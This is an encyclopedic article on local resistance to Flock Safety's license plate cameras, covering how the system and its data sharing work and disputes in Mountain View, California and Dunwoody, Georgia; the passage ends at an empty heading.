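# Local resistance to Flock Safety's license plate cameras in the United States

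## Flock Safety, its cameras and the first objections

Flock Safety is a private company based in Atlanta that makes and operates automated license plate readers (ALPRs). These are cameras with software that photograph passing vehicles, read their plates and store the time and place. Flock leases them to police departments, town governments, businesses and homeowner associations, and it runs the database in which police can later look up where a vehicle has been. It also offers video cameras, drones and Raven, an audio sensor sold to police to detect gunfire. Police credit the plate readers with recovering stolen cars and finding suspects and missing people, while opponents object that they create a record of where everyone drives. Since the beginning of 2025, a growing number of communities have ended their contracts or switched their cameras off, and in October and December 2026 the company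 announced large job cuts.

### The company and its leases

British police scientists invented license plate readers in 1976, and the first arrest made with their help, over a stolen car, came in 1981. Most makers sell them mainly to police, but Flock began with homeowners in mind. According to Flock Safety (2019), after a string of break-ins near Garrett Langley's new home, Langley offered the police footage from a home security camera, but they said it was too grainy to act on and that they needed a license plate. Langley, an electrical engineer, founded the company in 2017 with Matt Feury and Paige Todd, and the three built their first cameras by hand at Langley's dining room table. The company was a side project until a detective in DeKalb County, Georgia, told Langley that a camera had helped with a burglary case, and Langley then told the other two to quit their jobs.

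Flock Safety's undated media kit gives the company's vision as "to eliminate crime" and lists investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Axon, a police equipment maker that now sells its own plate readers. Homeowner associations are still customers, and Flock offers them a feature called the Safe List. Residents register their plates so that the association can quickly tell their cars from others after a crime, according to Flock's *Privacy and Ethics Factsheet*. These private customers drew one of the first objections. In a 2022 paper on the company, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) quoted a Flock speaker who said that neighborhoods, hotels, malls and hospitals might pay for a camera, but that "more often than not" only the police look at it. By that account, a homeowner association that buys a camera is extending a police network without a public vote.

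Flock owns its devices and charges customers a flat annual fee. According to 2021 purchasing papers from Riverside County, California, the fee covers the camera, its pole and solar panel, the cellular connection, maintenance, software, storage, and unlimited user accounts. If the customer does not renew, Flock removes the cameras. The price is modest for police equipment. A Flock order form for the police in Monroe, Washington, lists 22 cameras for $66,000 a year, or $3,000 per camera, over a first term of 24 months. With no wiring to lay and no hardware to buy, a town can have a working system for less than the cost of one more officer.

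Under Flock Safety's *End-User License Agreement (Insight Omnia Co-Op)* (2025), which covers customers who buy through a purchasing cooperative, a contract renews for at least another year unless one side gives notice 30 days before it ends. If someone steals or smashes a camera, the customer either pays a replacement fee or goes without, and gets no refund for the missing device. The customer owns the data, and Flock promises not to sell it, but the company keeps a perpetual right to use data stripped of identifying details, including to train its software. Flock may also disclose footage to government officials or other third parties if it has a "good faith belief" that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes, such as complying with a legal process or dealing with an emergency. Most councils probably read this clause as boilerplate when they signed.

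### One car past one camera

A Flock camera at the edge of a subdivision is probably a Falcon, which Flock Safety (2025) describes as solar-powered and motion-activated. A passing car triggers the camera, which photographs it from behind; the Town of Zionsville, Indiana, tells residents that its cameras capture the rear of the vehicle. The camera holds the image briefly, then sends it over the cellular network to servers that Flock rents from Amazon, according to a copy of Flock's policy that critics of the company keep online.

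Software on those servers reads the plate number and issuing state, and classifies the car by body type, make and color. It also identifies features that distinguish the car from others of the same model. Flock calls the result a Vehicle Fingerprint and lists bumper stickers, decals, roof racks and bike racks among its elements, along with missing or covered plates. Police can therefore still find a record of a car driven without its plate.

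The system adds the time and location and stores the result as a scan, which is a record of one vehicle passing one camera. In *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works*, on Flock's blog, Lieberman (2026) stresses that the data contain no names, birth dates or addresses and that the plate readers use no facial recognition. This is accurate, but police can still identify a vehicle's owner by looking up the plate in the state's registration records.

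The software then checks every scan against a hot list, a list of plates that police want to find, such as those of stolen cars. If a plate matches, police get an alert with the camera's location. The main list comes from the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a national police database. Flock Safety says it updates this list and the state lists at least every 24 hours, so a recovered car could stay on the list for most of a day. Each agency chooses which parts of the FBI's list to follow. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found this choice in a drop-down menu deep in the administrator's settings, where one option is "Immigration Violator". An agency that selects it gets an alert when a camera scans a car sought by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), but Flock does not alert ICE itself.

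Customers can also make their own hot lists, which gives them some say in what counts as a reason to watch for a car. A Flock Safety sales sheet included in a Wisconsin council's meeting papers shows sample alerts for a stolen vehicle, a known sex offender and a suspended student who has driven onto campus. The student may not have committed any crime.

The gray sedan is on no list, so no alert goes out and the scan stays in storage for a set time, called the retention period. For years Flock's default was 30 days. *How Does Flock Handle License Plate Data Deletion?* (Colwell, 2026) gives the current default as seven days, although a contract or a state law can set a shorter or longer period. When the period ends, an automatic rule on Amazon's servers permanently deletes the scan, unless the law or the customer's own obligations require someone to keep it, for instance as evidence.

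Suppose somebody burgles a house in the subdivision that night, and a neighbor remembers a gray car with a sticker. Without asking a judge first, a detective can run a search, which is a query for past scans of a plate or of vehicles fitting a description. The detective doesn't need a plate number and can search by color, body type, sticker, place and a two-hour window. The results include the sedan, probably with several other cars, and the detective can then search for the sedan's plate at other cameras. The detective has to enter a reason, and a search log records who searched, when, for what and with what stated reason.

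The detective can search other agencies' cameras through two kinds of sharing. In one-to-one sharing, one agency gives another named agency access to its cameras. Network lookup is a statewide or national setting that lets agencies search one another's cameras if each has turned it on. A network lookup can cover a very large number of cameras. According to TechSpot, a Texas department searched more than 103,000 devices in a single homicide investigation.

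Flock and its critics describe this process very differently. In a sheet of myths and facts for local officials, Flock Safety responds to the charge of mass surveillance by saying that its cameras do not continuously track vehicles and that nobody ever opens the images that match no search or alert. Each scan does record a vehicle at only one place and time. But an officer who searches for a plate gets all of its scans in order, and with enough cameras they show a route, a workplace and a home street. The dispute is therefore less about individual photographs than about how many cameras a search covers, how many days it goes back and who may run it. Most of the later disputes are about who controlled these settings.

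People often mistake Flock's cameras for speed cameras, which photograph a car to support a fine when the driver is over the limit. A Flock camera photographs every car and keeps the record in case police want it later, although almost all the drivers are suspected of nothing. It does not measure speed. Police have occasionally used Flock data to write a ticket, though Lieberman writes that customers do not use the cameras for traffic citations. The Jefferson County Sheriff's Office in Colorado promises only that it will not conduct traffic enforcement "based solely on an ALPR alert".

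### The size of the network

By 2024 Flock had cameras in more than 4,000 cities in 42 states. In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Flock cameras were in more than 6,000 communities and recorded 20 billion scans a month. The company told NPR that month that more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use its cameras (also published by OPB as *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras*, 2026).

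The best figure for the number of Flock cameras is over 120,000, which the company gave the news site Axios in August 2026 for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras*. This Week in Security's *Vigilantism comes for Flock* gives a higher figure of at least 135,000. Both numbers probably come from Flock, which has a commercial interest in looking big, but no outside count contradicts them.

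The 20 billion scans and 120,000 cameras work out to about 5,500 scans per camera per day. Lieberman reports that Flock's software reads characters with over 96 percent accuracy and gets the state right over 97 percent of the time. Lieberman doesn't say whether the first figure refers to whole plates, but if it does, an average camera could misread up to 220 plates a day, for example by taking a 7 for a 2. Nearly all of these errors do no harm, because police are alerted only if the misread number matches one on a hot list. Flock tells officers to check the photograph before they act on an alert.

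### Objections up to February 2026

For its first seven years, the company met objections mainly from civil liberties groups. Ordinary residents had little way of knowing where the cameras were. In October 2024 Will Freeman, an activist in Colorado, launched DeFlock, a website with a map on which anyone can mark the location of a plate reader. Flock sent the project a cease-and-desist letter in January 2025. The map stayed up, and by February 2026 volunteers had marked more than 76,000 readers, according to an NPR report that Michigan Public also published as *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). That is well short of Flock's own total, but enough for people to find the cameras on their way to work. DeFlock also began listing places that had dropped the company.

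Immigration turned a hobbyist's map into a political issue. In 2025 the news outlet 404 Media found that local police had run thousands of searches connected with immigration enforcement. In August of that year Flock admitted to pilot programs with two federal agencies, after Langley had denied having federal contracts. "We clearly communicated poorly," Langley said in a statement, and the company ended the pilots. The late correction hurt many councils because they had already repeated the company's assurances to their residents.

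Some of the early departures had other causes. In October 2025, Hillsborough, North Carolina, announced that it was ending its relationship with Flock, citing the "good faith belief" clause on disclosing data. In Staunton, Virginia, Langley's own statements contributed to the city's decision to leave. In a September interview, Langley called DeFlock "terroristic", a remark for which Langley later apologized. Langley then wrote in an email to customers that Flock and the police were under "coordinated attack" by activists who wanted to defund the police and "normalize lawlessness". Staunton's police chief, Jim Williams, replied that the critics in Staunton were local citizens raising concerns and that their questions were "democracy in action". A few days later, the city published the exchange and announced that it was ending its contract.

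Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, tried to save the city's Flock system by restricting it. They withdrew the city's data from the statewide and national lookups, shared it with only two local agencies, and cut the retention period from 30 days to 14. In December 2025 the deputy chief, Collin Seay, defended the city's 36 cameras before the council as a valuable technology "that has worked". Most of the residents who spoke afterwards opposed them. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped that guardrails would be enough but concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock. The council voted to end the contract even though the city had already conceded most of what critics usually ask for on sharing, which suggests that residents doubted the settings would hold.

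Santa Cruz, California, followed on January 13, 2026, less than two years after its contract began. The city had only eight cameras. Council member Susie O'Hara complained that a company worth billions kept "making mistakes" with the city's data.

In February, many people who had never attended a council meeting heard of Flock. The previous October, the company had announced a partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company. The plan was to let police using Flock's software request video from Ring owners through a Ring feature called Community Requests, which owners could refuse. Then Ring ran a Super Bowl advertisement for Search Party, a separate feature that lets a user upload a photo of a lost dog and have neighbors' cameras look for it. Many viewers found it creepy, and it was easy to imagine the same search being used to find a person. Soon afterwards, Flock and Ring dropped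 the planned partnership.

Flock had no part in the advertisement, and its spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had not known it was coming (Gioino, 2026, *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*). Ring said that the integration had never gone live, that no videos had passed between the services, and that the work would have taken "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". That may be true, but given the timing, the public reaction probably played a role too. Gioino's article presents the wave of cancelled contracts as growing out of the advertisement, but Hillsborough, Staunton, Flagstaff and Santa Cruz had all decided to cancel before the game. The advertisement more likely gave a national audience to a movement that was already winning local votes.

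On February 17, NPR reported that at least 30 localities had cancelled their contracts or deactivated their cameras since the beginning of 2025, many of them in the preceding three months. The list also included Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Eugene, Oregon, which NPR described, along with Flagstaff and Santa Cruz, as liberal college towns. Cancellations later spread beyond such towns. In August, the council of Lago Vista, Texas, which Donald Trump had carried by 20 points, voted unanimously to end its contract. Thirty is well under one percent of the more than 5,000 agencies that use Flock, and the company answered that new police customers far outnumbered the departing ones. The count still mattered because it showed other councils that they could leave.

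That same month Brian Merchant reported in the newsletter *Blood in the Machine* that people in at least five states had begun taking the cameras down themselves. BGR's *People Across The US Are Tearing Down Flock's Traffic Cameras* starts from Merchant's findings and extends the complaint to the company's other devices, including Raven, to which Flock had added the detection of "distress" sounds such as screaming. Raven had always detected more than gunshots. In a police contract, Flock Safety (2026) defines it as a detector of programmed sounds that include breaking glass and street racing. BGR also cites a DeFlock tally of at least 50 cities, which is higher than NPR's partly because it includes places that rejected the cameras before installing any.

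Later cases show how the dispute developed. In Mountain View, California, the police chief shut down all 30 cameras in February 2026 because outside agencies had been searching them without the city's permission (City of Berkeley, 2026). Dunwoody, Georgia, learned what Flock's staff could see. In Los Angeles, cars were wrongly flagged as stolen, and in Braselton, Georgia, the police chief was charged with using the system to stalk people. Roanoke, Virginia, found audio sensors in places it had not approved. Denver replaced Flock with Axon, while residents of Norfolk, Virginia, went to court over whether police need a warrant. State governments intervened in Texas and Florida. League City, Texas, put the cameras to a popular vote, and Oklahoma City renewed its contract.

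## Mountain View, California: searches the city had not allowed

The city council of Mountain View, in Silicon Valley, approved a pilot program for Flock's cameras in May 2024, and the first camera went live on August 14 at the corner of Charleston and San Antonio roads. City policy let another California agency search the data only if the police chief or a designee approved and the agency accepted the city's rules, including a ban on using the data for immigration enforcement. About 75 agencies had that approval. Emily Ann Ramos, now the mayor, voted for the pilot despite some doubts because the city wanted to be "hip to technology", as Ramos recalled in KTVU's *2 Bay Area mayors disagree over ending Flock surveillance contracts*.

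In July 2025 the city's newspaper asked the police for records of searches of the camera system. The police audited the system regularly but had mainly checked their own officers' searches, according to the Mountain View Voice (2026). The request helped prompt a deeper audit. By early January 2026 the police had discovered that agencies they had never approved could access the system through two settings, national lookup and statewide lookup.

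National lookup had been on from August until sometime in November 2024, when the city had only one camera. Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) lists the federal bodies that searched the camera's data in those months. They were offices of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) in Kentucky and Nashville, Air Force bases in Virginia and Ohio, the inspector general of the General Services Administration, and the Lake Mead National Recreation Area in Nevada. The city said that ICE was not involved. Flock had kept no records from that period showing whether the searches returned any Mountain View scans.

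Statewide lookup stayed on much longer, from the day the first camera went live until the police disabled the feature on January 5, 2026. It covered 29 of the city's 30 cameras; the thirtieth was not installed until January 16. The Voice counted roughly 600,000 searches in the logs by more than 250 unapproved California agencies between December 2024 and December 2025, or about 1,500 a day. The total includes searches unrelated to Mountain View, because a statewide search covers every participating camera at once and Flock logs it with every agency whose cameras it covered. An officer in San Diego looking for a car in San Diego adds one to Mountain View's total. The purpose of the searches is unknown because the police blacked out the stated reasons before releasing the logs. Police chief Mike Canfield said that nothing in a first review had "jumped off the page".

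California's license plate reader law, Senate Bill 34 of 2015, lets police share plate data with other agencies in the state but bans sharing it with federal or out-of-state agencies. State law also bans sharing it for immigration enforcement. The national setting therefore broke state law, as Canfield acknowledged to the council, while the statewide setting, which was used far more, broke only the city's own stricter policy. One of the 75 agencies the city had approved was the El Cajon police department, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 out-of-state agencies. El Cajon had run about 7,000 searches that covered Mountain View's cameras. Mountain View cut off El Cajon's access on the day the Voice asked about it.

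Nobody has established who turned the settings on. In its January statement, the city said Flock had enabled the national setting without the police department's permission or knowledge. A Flock spokesperson had said that the settings "are always under the control of the agency", according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Mountain View Council votes to get rid of license plate cameras* (2026). The police were more careful in their February report to the council. According to the Mountain View Voice's summary, an administrator could turn either lookup on or off with a "single click", but Flock could not say how anyone had enabled them because the relevant logs did not exist when the cameras were installed. The police also wrote that Flock had never mentioned either setting in its meetings and training sessions. National lookup was active from the camera's first day, so a default or a step during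 installation seems more likely than a later decision by a Mountain View officer, though without the logs this is a guess.

The police also failed to catch the searches sooner. They wrote in their report that they had checked outside agencies' access at "random intervals" and found no violations, although the city's log contained searches by more than 250 unapproved agencies. "Why wasn't it caught sooner? I couldn't tell you," Canfield told the Voice.

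The newspaper published its investigation on January 30, and on February 2 Canfield shut down all 30 cameras. "I personally no longer have confidence in this particular vendor," he wrote in *Message to the Community from Police Chief Mike Canfield* (2026). He added that assurances he had given residents "were not grounded in the Flock system's actual practice". On February 24 the council voted unanimously to terminate the contract (City of Mountain View, *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety*, 2026).

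The Palo Alto Daily Post reported that Chief Canfield told the council the cameras had helped in 87 commercial burglary cases, 65 car burglaries and 42 home burglaries, and had helped police identify or arrest 41 suspects. The city had paid Flock $154,650. At the meeting, council member Chris Clark raised the idea of letting police keep searching Flock's database without having any cameras in the city. The Mountain View Voice reported that his colleagues were uncomfortable keeping a relationship with a company they were dropping, and that one of them, Alison Hicks, said it could complicate the city's attempt to get money back.

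### How a search crosses town lines

If a detective in Fresno searches for a car, the search covers Fresno's own cameras and those of every agency that has granted Fresno one-to-one sharing. An administrator can grant this access to one agency at a time or in bulk, for example to all agencies within ten miles, as Langley explained in Flock Safety's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). If Fresno has turned on statewide lookup, the detective can also search the cameras of every other California agency that has done the same. In states that allow it, national lookup extends the search to participating agencies across the country, but the officer must enter a complete plate number and cannot search by description, such as for a gray sedan with a sticker.

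With one-to-one sharing, someone in Mountain View has to approve an agency such as Fresno's before it can search the city's data. A lookup setting allows searches without that approval, and Mountain View's police learn about them only if they read the log.

An agency that wants to use national lookup must open its own cameras to every other agency on it. In August 2025, Flock told the office of Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had questioned the company about its sharing, that 75 percent of its police customers were enrolled. Wyden (2025) gave the sharing requirement as a likely reason so many had joined. The requirement is a fair exchange between police departments, and it also benefits Flock, because each new member makes the network more valuable to the others. But a chief who joins to find a fugitive in another state may be thinking much more about searching other agencies' cameras than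 about letting them search the department's own.

The police in Mount Prospect, Illinois, described a similar experience to Garcia and Krishnamoorthi (2025), two members of Congress who were investigating Flock. They said nobody had told them that joining the national lookup would let other agencies search their data without an agreement. They found out after a Texas sheriff's office had searched for a woman who had had an abortion, and they then left the lookup. Flock added a warning label to the enrollment screen in April 2025.

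Flock has also let some agencies search its network without giving anything in return. In November 2026, the Arizona Center for Investigative Reporting identified at least eight Arizona agencies that had searched the network without buying Flock cameras or holding a paid contract. Markovich (2026), in *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock’s National Database Through No-Cost Deals*, counted more than 110,000 such searches over roughly four years. The agencies gained access through free agreements with Flock or through other agencies, and officials told Markovich that Flock had sometimes approached them with the offer. The count comes from search logs that the website Have I Been Flocked collects through public records requests. The site has logs from only a fraction of Flock's customers, so the true number is probably much higher.

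The Phoenix police ran more than 100,000 of the searches. Jeri Williams, the police chief at the time, signed a no-cost agreement with Flock in June 2021, although the department already had plate readers from Motorola. The agreement never went before the city council. A city spokesperson said that Flock's cameras had helped solve murders and missing persons cases. Phoenix let the agreement lapse in the summer of 2026, but its officers kept searching for months because, the spokesperson said, Flock was slow to remove their access. Residents who object to plate readers usually ask their council to remove cameras, but Phoenix had no Flock cameras of its own and no contract for the council to vote on.

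### How the data reached immigration enforcement

Flock itself gave immigration agencies access in 2025. According to a timeline in Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data With ICE?* (2026), Homeland Security Investigations had a trial account from March 3 to May 1, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, had one from May 9 to August 24. Flock told Wyden's office that CBP ran about 200 searches and Homeland Security Investigations about 175. CBP could use the national lookup, so a single search could cover the cameras of thousands of agencies. Flock's main answer to the question in its title is "No", but 404 Media's *ICE, Secret Service, Navy All Had Access to Flock's Nationwide Network* points out that Homeland Security Investigations is a division of ICE.

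The pilots were small, but Flock's inaccurate statements to its customers did more damage. Many departments had agreed to share data through the national lookup after the company assured them that it gave the Department of Homeland Security no access. Flock later admitted to Wyden that "due to internal miscommunication" it had given customers inaccurate information while the pilots were running.

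Flock's timeline also helps explain how federal agencies were able to search Mountain View's camera data. The ATF offices in Louisville and Nashville had trial accounts throughout the autumn of 2024, and Flock's regular customers include national parks and military bases. Until August 2025, federal users could be part of the lookup networks. Flock calls the timeline a full list of its federal pilots, but it may be incomplete, because it omits the Secret Service, which Flock had told Wyden's office was a participant.

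Since 2024, Illinois law has prohibited out-of-state police from searching the state's cameras in investigations of immigration offenses, abortion or gender-affirming care. Flock first enforced this by requiring outside agencies to attest that they would comply, but later discovered that some were still entering prohibited reasons for their searches. In late August 2025, Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias announced that a state audit had found that Flock gave CBP access to Illinois plate data, which he said violated state law. After ending the pilot, Flock said it would label federal customers as a separate category of user and no longer add them to statewide or national lookup (Flock Safety, 2025). Flock could less easily blame its customers in Illinois than in Mountain View, because Flock itself had chosen to open the federal accounts.

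After the pilots ended, local officers could still search on a federal agent's behalf, a practice researchers call the side door. The thousands of immigration searches that 404 Media found in 2025 were of this kind. Axios' *Washington police data gaps let the feds in, report finds* (2025) describes a later example, in which a user at the Yakima County Sheriff's Office in Washington State ran two plate searches across 89 networks and gave the reason as "ICE". In several other cases, according to Wyden, local officers gave federal agents their passwords. The log then shows a local user, so an agency that has refused to share data with ICE cannot tell that a federal agent ran the search.

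Some police departments have shared with immigration agents directly. The University of Washington's Center for Human Rights examined Flock logs from across the state for *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), whose findings are among the most systematic so far. At least eight Washington agencies, including the police in Yakima, Auburn and Lakewood, had turned on one-to-one sharing with the Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol had also searched the cameras of at least ten more departments, among them Renton and Mukilteo, that had not explicitly given it access, most likely through the CBP pilot. Responding to a report on Washington, Flock Safety said that it contained many inaccuracies and that customers have complete control over their sharing relationships. The claim of complete control fits the eight agencies that turned on sharing, but it does not fit well with the searches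 of departments that had not explicitly given access.

Evidence on searches for ICE is getting harder to collect. The counts by 404 Media and the Washington researchers depended on officers typing words such as "ICE" or "immigration" into the reason field, and on agencies releasing their logs. Flock now blocks searches that contain those words in several states, which gives officers a motive to write something else. In December 2025 the company also masked what it calls sensitive fields in the logs that agencies keep of outside searches. It did so to keep records requests from exposing officers and active investigations, but the public learned about most of these searches through such requests. A drop in logged searches for ICE in 2026 would therefore not prove that officers are running fewer of them.

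In March, Langley (2026) announced in *Fewer Victims, Stronger Safeguards* that Flock would again work with other federal law enforcement agencies, under three conditions. A local agency must first make itself visible to federal users, a federal agency must then request access, and the local agency must accept. Local agencies are hidden by default, and those in California and Virginia stay hidden altogether. Langley wrote that Flock has no contracts with ICE or other parts of Homeland Security, but also that some law enforcement contracts are too sensitive to discuss publicly, which makes the assurance hard for outsiders to check.

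### Who controls the data

On February 3, the day after Canfield shut off the cameras, Flock Safety (2026) emailed police across California. The company called customers' ownership and control of their data its "bedrock principle." It conceded that out-of-state sharing had occurred in some California communities and that "clearer guidance and stronger safeguards" would have helped them comply with the law. Flock did not explain in the email what had gone wrong in Mountain View, and a spokesperson did not answer when KTVU asked directly.

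The ACLU replies that the contracts give the customer much less control than Flock suggests. After its Massachusetts branch collected agreements from across the state, the ACLU reported that Flock's default contract lets the company disclose an agency's data for "investigative purposes", even if the agency allows only its own officers to see it. The ACLU's Jay Stanley then compared the standard terms of February 16, 2026, with earlier versions. The customer still owns the data under the new terms, but Flock alone decides how, when and in what form the customer can access it. The new terms also omit an earlier flat promise not to sell customer data, although Flock still makes that promise on its website.

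These clauses set out what Flock may do, but they are not evidence that it has handed over a town's scans against the town's wishes. The company has a point about ordinary settings, since Mountain View's police turned off statewide lookup themselves once they knew about it. But they had owned the data for almost 17 months without knowing that the setting existed. Flock answers that customers can inspect every search in the log. Several Washington police departments refused to release their logs to the university's researchers, arguing that the logs were not public records because the departments had never consulted them. Customers who don't read their logs have to rely on Flock, whose chief communications officer told the press that "it is not Flock's job to police the police". Wyden quoted that remark back to the company.

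Flock had already changed its system in California by the time Mountain View discovered the problem. It disabled national lookup for all agencies in the state in March 2025, and in June it blocked out-of-state agencies from setting up new sharing relationships with California agencies. With its customers' consent, it also revoked the remaining one-to-one sharing with other states. This happened in June 2025 according to the February email, but in November according to Flock's website, so some California data may still have been leaving the state during those five months. None of these changes affected statewide lookup, which is legal, so other California agencies could still search Mountain View's camera data.

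In July 2025 Flock added a filter that checks the reason an officer types for a search. If the reason contains a blocked word related to immigration or reproductive health care, the search does not run on California data. Senator Wyden concluded that such filters are easy to get around, because an officer can write "investigation" instead. In a set of 11.4 million searches that the EFF obtained, more than 14 percent listed only "investigation" as the reason, with no case number. Wyden also found a setting that let officers enter a case number and omit the reason when they searched other agencies' data, leaving the filter no text to check. Flock removed the setting in August 2025, shortly after Wyden's staff asked about it.

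Since December 2025, every search has also required an offense type, which the officer picks from a list based on the FBI's crime categories. Supervisors can compare the offense type with the case file, although the requirement does not make the officer's typed explanation more specific. An officer doing a favor for a federal agent can still pick "robbery", and the software can't detect that the entry is false. The filter probably stops careless searches and searches by officers who did not know the California rules, but it does little to stop an officer who knows the rules and wants to help ICE.

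Agencies can also rebuild a wide network without any lookup setting. In *Public Policy vs. Private Sharing*, an analysis for Have I Been Flocked, a site that campaigns against the cameras, H.C. van Pelt argues that police have increasingly turned to one-to-one sharing as states have tightened their laws. Van Pelt says they are recreating, "one checkbox at a time", what legislators dismantled. Much of this sharing is legal, but each new partner brings in more officers who might run a search for someone else. Lisa Femia, a lawyer at the EFF, told the Voice that departments should limit their number of partners for this reason.

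The Santa Clara County sheriff had gone further, giving no outside agency access, though deputies might look something up on request. The supervisors voted to end the county's Flock contract anyway, on the same day as Mountain View's council. The vote angered the small city of Saratoga, which pays the sheriff for its policing and had 72 Flock cameras, 65 of them bought with residents' money. The cameras stayed up, but the deputies could no longer use them.

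## Dunwoody, Georgia: what company staff and AI search tools can see

Dunwoody, a suburb north of Atlanta, has used Flock's cameras since 2019. Its police watch live video in a control room called the Real Time Crime Center, which runs on Flock's software. The video comes from the city's cameras and from private cameras whose owners share them with the police, including some inside the Marcus Jewish Community Center of Atlanta. According to *Welcome to Dunwoody's Virtual Human Zoo*, a critic's post, the community center asked in September 2024 why the police wanted access, and a police major replied that it was "solely for real-time critical incident response." The community center then agreed to share its cameras, including those at its pool and in its gymnastics rooms and fitness studios.

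Jason Hunyar, a Dunwoody resident, filed a public records request for the logs of who had opened the city's cameras, and found Flock sales employees among the users. On July 23, 2025, a business development manager viewed three of the community center's cameras, under labels that referred to a gym and the main pool, according to the Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Dunwoody approves Flock contract after delays over security and privacy concerns* (2026). On September 30 a vice president viewed a camera labeled "Gymnastics". It was the only camera the vice president opened that day, a speaker told the city council, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Transcript for Dunwoody, GA, Council Meeting* (2026). Hunyar had first raised the matter with the council in January 2026. The accusation reached a much larger audience through a blog post by Hunyar, *Why Are Flock Employees Watching Our Children?*

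Flock confirmed that its staff had accessed the cameras and said they did so to demonstrate the product. Dunwoody belonged to Flock's "demo partner program", in which a city authorizes selected Flock employees to show new features on the city's live system. 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "No one is spying on children in parks." In a blog post, the company called claims of improper conduct false and said people online were calling well-intentioned employees predators. It also pointed out that Hunyar could make the complaint only because Flock keeps access logs.

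The sales explanation is plausible. Mayor Lynn Deutsch asked for more information and learned that the staff had been preparing "for a potential sales call with another law enforcement agency". Have I Been Flocked, the campaign site, describes Flock executives searching the national network at midnight for "rocket cars and unicycles", which sounds more like showing off software than stalking someone. The logs record who opened a camera and when, but not why, and nothing published so far proves a worse motive.

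Even if the staff meant no harm, they may not have had permission. Flock relies on the city's consent, but the cameras belonged to the community center. If the critic's account of the 2024 exchange is right, the center had agreed to emergency use by police, and nobody had asked it about sales calls. Flock also told the public on its website that "nobody from Flock Safety is accessing or monitoring your footage", which was untrue in Dunwoody. Have I Been Flocked complains in *Flock Dodges Dunwoody Question with Demo Defense* that Hunyar had only asked why sales staff were looking into a gymnastics room, and that Flock responded as if accused of a crime.

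City records obtained by the site show that in February 2026 six Flock employees held "Owner" accounts on the Dunwoody police system. These accounts had the same level of access as a department administrator's, with control over searches, cameras, users and hot lists. When the employees searched other departments' cameras, those departments' logs showed the searches as coming from the Dunwoody police. Even a police chief who read the logs carefully, which Mountain View's police had not done, would have had no reason to suspect that the searcher worked for Flock.

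The Atlanta Community Press Collective reported in *Dunwoody Flock contract deferred again over security and legal concerns* (2026) that four other police departments could also watch the community center's feed live, although it was labeled "do not share" in Flock's system. Dunwoody police corrected the error and said that the other departments could not view recordings.

### Why Dunwoody stayed

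The council postponed its vote on a new agreement in February and again in March. On April 13, 2026, it approved the agreement unanimously, and the crowd booed and chanted "shame", according to the AJC (2026), Atlanta's daily newspaper. Deutsch said she was "very frustrated and angry" about the community center and was "not excusing it at all", according to Rough Draft Atlanta. She said Flock had apologized to the center.

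Council members presented the deal as a way to keep the cameras' public safety benefits while addressing residents' objections. Under the 12-month agreement, the city owns the data, Flock may not sell it or use it in advertising, and city leaders decide whether any federal agency gets access, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Dunwoody sets 'guardrails' for Flock surveillance cameras use*. Flock promises most of this to all its customers. The city gained more from its other demands. Flock may no longer use Dunwoody's cameras for demonstrations or its data to train models, and it must alert the city to security breaches, according to Rough Draft Atlanta and to Ban the Cams' *Dunwoody City Council approves twice-delayed Flock contract* (2026), a summary on an opponents' site. The training ban departs from Flock's standard terms, which let the company train its software on customers' data after removing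 identifying details.

Flock also promised to train its employees to hold demonstrations only in more public places, such as retail parking lots. This will keep gymnasts in other cities out of the demonstrations, but the demonstrations will continue, and shoppers will not know about them either.

Dunwoody has more Flock products than it did before the dispute. The council also bought 911 call-handling software for $15,000 and a drone program for $200,000, according to Axios' *After delays and security concerns, Dunwoody approves Flock agreement* (2026). The software sends live audio and transcripts of emergency calls to the crime center, where the police already watch the cameras.

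### Exposed cameras and stolen logins

Benn Jordan, a YouTuber and security researcher, prompted the council's first postponement by showing Dunwoody's leaders that an outsider could get into Flock's camera system. In 2025 Jordan had found about 60 to 70 Flock cameras streaming live video to the open internet without a password, and 404 Media published the finding that December.

Many of the exposed cameras were Condors, a model that Flock sells for watching people. An operator can turn, tilt and zoom a Condor, or the camera can automatically zoom in on faces and follow a person. It produces continuous video of anyone who passes, with or without a license plate. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes the reporters who viewed the open feeds. They saw one camera zoom in on a woman walking her dog near Atlanta, another film children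 on a swing set, and a third track a man rollerblading along a path in Brookhaven, the suburb next to Dunwoody.

Flock blamed Verizon, which it said had supplied the wrong SIM cards for the devices, and said it fixed the problem as soon as it found out, according to a blog post by Dwyer (2026). Verizon did not publicly respond. A supplier's mistake may well explain how the cameras became reachable, but it doesn't explain why anyone could then watch their video without a password.

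Police logins are another weak point. In 2025, lawmakers found evidence that criminals had stolen some customers' passwords and shared them online, according to TechCrunch's *Lawmakers say stolen police logins are exposing Flock surveillance cameras to hackers*. Jordan gave them a screenshot of a Russian cybercrime forum that appeared to offer Flock logins for sale. Dan Haley, Flock's chief legal officer, replied that since November 2024 the company had turned on multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password, by default for new customers. He said 97 percent of its law enforcement customers used it. With more than 5,000 agencies on the system, the other 3 percent would be roughly 150, and each of their logins may also give access to other agencies' cameras.

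In another leak in 2026, some of the reasons police had typed for their searches, and in some cases the plates they were looking for, appeared in ordinary search engines, as 404 Media reported in *Flock Leaked Cops' License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing*. Flock confirmed the exposure. A suspect who checked could have learned that the police were looking for them.

### Searching for people instead of plates

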